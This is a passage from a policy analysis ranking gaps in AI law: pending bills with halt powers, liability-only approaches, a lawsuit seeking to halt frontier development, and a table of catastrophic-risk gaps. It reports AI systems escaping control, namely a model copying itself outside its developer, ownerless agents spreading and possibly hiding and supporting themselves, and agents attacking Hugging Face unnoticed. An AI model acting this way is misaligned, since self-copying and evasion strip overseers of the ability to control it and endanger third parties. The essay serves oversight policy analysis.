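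Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly cover the San Francisco model if the company never sold it. The Act would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, describes the aim more modestly, saying companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide use.

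The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the power to issue emergency halt orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028. Until then, officials could order a halt but would have few reliable ways to identify which model required one.

The three bills' agreement about blocking dangerous models is informative, but less so than three independent findings would be, because their drafters were reading news about the same incidents and many probably consulted the same experts. A bill's supporters also have no reason to search for an older statute that already grants the power they want.

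An auditor should also check which existing protections a bill would remove. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws. If the federal power turned out to be weak, the country could end up with less protection than before. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes a similar criticism of a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, arguing that the draft could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.

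Drafting alone won't make halt powers work in practice. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify an order, who would provide it, and whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Suppose a week's halt costs a developer $100 million, and an incident that the halt would prevent costs $10 billion. The halt is worth ordering if the chance of the incident is above 1%. Few officials would feel confident telling 1% from 0.1%, and a developer that thinks the order is mistaken will go to court. A bill could help by listing events that automatically trigger a pause, such as a model copying itself outside the company.

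### The case for relying on lawsuits instead

The Trump administration largely opposes new rules for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Vice President JD Vance has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

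There is a good case for this view. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so a company that expects to pay for accidents can look for the cheapest effective precaution without waiting for instructions. A regulator might require the wrong test for years. An official who can block a release can use that power to favour one company or for political reasons. Courts, by contrast, award damages for harm that has happened.

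But the argument works only if a victim can identify the company, prove the claim and collect the money. For the largest harms, the company won't be able to pay the full damages, so it will take too little care. The argument also fails for the San Francisco copy. The copy may be the best warning anyone gets, but it hurt nobody, so there is nothing to sue over.

The administration doesn't seem to rely on liability alone, since the task force wants reports before anyone sues. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Limiting liability is sensible if it only reduces fines, because a company that expects a fine for every report will report less. Extending the protection to victims' claims would undermine the incentive that Bessent and Sacks are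 counting on. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as, in effect, formalising the administration's present approach to releases. If so, the main disagreement is whether officials should control releases under a statute, with deadlines and appeals, or by informal pressure.

### Asking a judge to halt development

On 12 November 2026, non-profits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). No regulator has the power to do this. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Public Citizen had also signed a letter, published by ARI (2026),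 to ask the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

The non-profits have to show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that staff time diverted to fight a harmful practice can count as such a loss. The non-profits must then persuade a judge that developing frontier models is unfair, although no statute prohibits it. The leaders' warnings are useful evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but they don't establish that a particular model is dangerous. The companies can also argue that a halt would delay medical and scientific benefits.

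A judge therefore seems unlikely to order a complete halt. The judge would have to define "frontier development" precisely enough to enforce the order, supervise five companies' research, and explain why their competitors may continue. A narrower order seems more plausible, such as one that stops companies from running cyberattack tests on internet-connected computers.

The case also directly tests the prevention gap. If the judge dismisses it because such decisions belong to the legislature, the ruling will confirm that existing law contains no general power to halt development. Even a narrow order would show that courts have more power to prevent harm than an inventory of regulators suggests.

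### Ranking the gaps

The table ranks the main gaps by how much they matter for catastrophic risk, based on four criteria: how large the loss could be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the prospect of paying compensation could deter it, and whether anyone could step in before it happened.

| Rank | Gap | Possible loss | Reversible? | Could compensation deter it? | Could anyone step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
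| 1 | Weak powers over training and internal use | Global catastrophe | Perhaps not | Barely | The developer, if it notices |
| 2 | Agents that have spread or have no known owner | Very large | With difficulty | No, if nobody can be identified | Hosting companies and police, briefly |
| 3 | Losses larger than a company can pay | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Partly | Only up to what it could lose | Insurers, if cover is compulsory |
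| 4 | Nobody careless, or nobody with the required state of mind | Usually what a few victims lose | Usually | Yes, if legislators change the rule | Often |
| 5 | Harm spread across many principals | Large in total | Mostly | Yes, if someone can claim for everyone | Yes, once someone detects it |
| 6 | Small losses that cost too much to prove | Small for each victim | Yes | Yes | Banks, sellers and card companies |

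The harm left uncovered by the first gap could be the largest and the hardest to reverse, and the threat of having to pay compensation would barely deter it. The Strategist cites the Australian panel's ratings in comparing loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. A developer might lose control of a model before any customer has used it, when nobody outside the company can require a safeguard without going to court. The EU has the best powers to act before harm occurs, but even these may not apply.

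The gap for ownerless agents ranks second because many of these agents would begin as a developer's model, so better control over training and internal use would prevent part of the problem. Police powers to chase copies, by contrast, would not help with a disaster inside a developer. Ownerless agents also currently need electricity, servers and usually money, which gives hosting companies and banks a chance to stop them. If agents become able to hide and support themselves easily, this gap should rank first.

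Uncompensated losses rank third, even though they could include the $200 billion power cut. Legislators can restore some of the missing deterrence with compulsory insurance or a fee on large training runs, and a country can rebuild a power grid, though it can't bring back the people who died. This gap is also part of the reason the first gap ranks highest, because powers to prevent disasters would matter less if companies could pay for any disaster.

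The missing mental element ranks fourth, though lawyers give it more attention than that rank suggests. Most harms in this gap have victims who survive and losses that a court can measure. A failure-to-prevent offence or strict liability would fill much of the gap without any new technology. The gap adds to catastrophic risk indirectly, because if nobody is held responsible for small break-ins, companies have less reason to fix the weakness that could later cause a large one.

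High prices set by independent agents could cost consumers billions, but competition authorities can change the rules after they discover the problem, and the economy will survive the delay. Unauthorised purchases rank last because a bank can reverse a payment, though a person who loses a month's rent to a mistaken purchase may reasonably rank them higher.

Some arithmetic supports that person's objection. Suppose the $200 billion power cut has a 1% chance of happening each year, which is an average annual loss of $2 billion. If agents' mistaken purchases cost 20 million people $150 each per year, the total is $3 billion a year. On average, the gap at the bottom of the table would then cost more than one of the gaps near the top. A 0.1% annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster, an average of $10 billion a year, would reverse the result, but nobody has good evidence for that probability. The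 ranking is therefore only as reliable as a guess about events that have never happened, and legislators would be making a mistake if they used it to put off cheap consumer reforms. It is a better guide to where to send scarce technical inspectors, because a loss of control is more urgent than a refund.

Another objection is that the first gap is really a lack of information. OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so an official with a halt power would have had no reason to use it. The gap still ranks first, but the objection affects how to fill it. Officials need mandatory reports of escapes that injured nobody, and inspectors who can read a developer's logs, at least as early as they need the power to stop a model.
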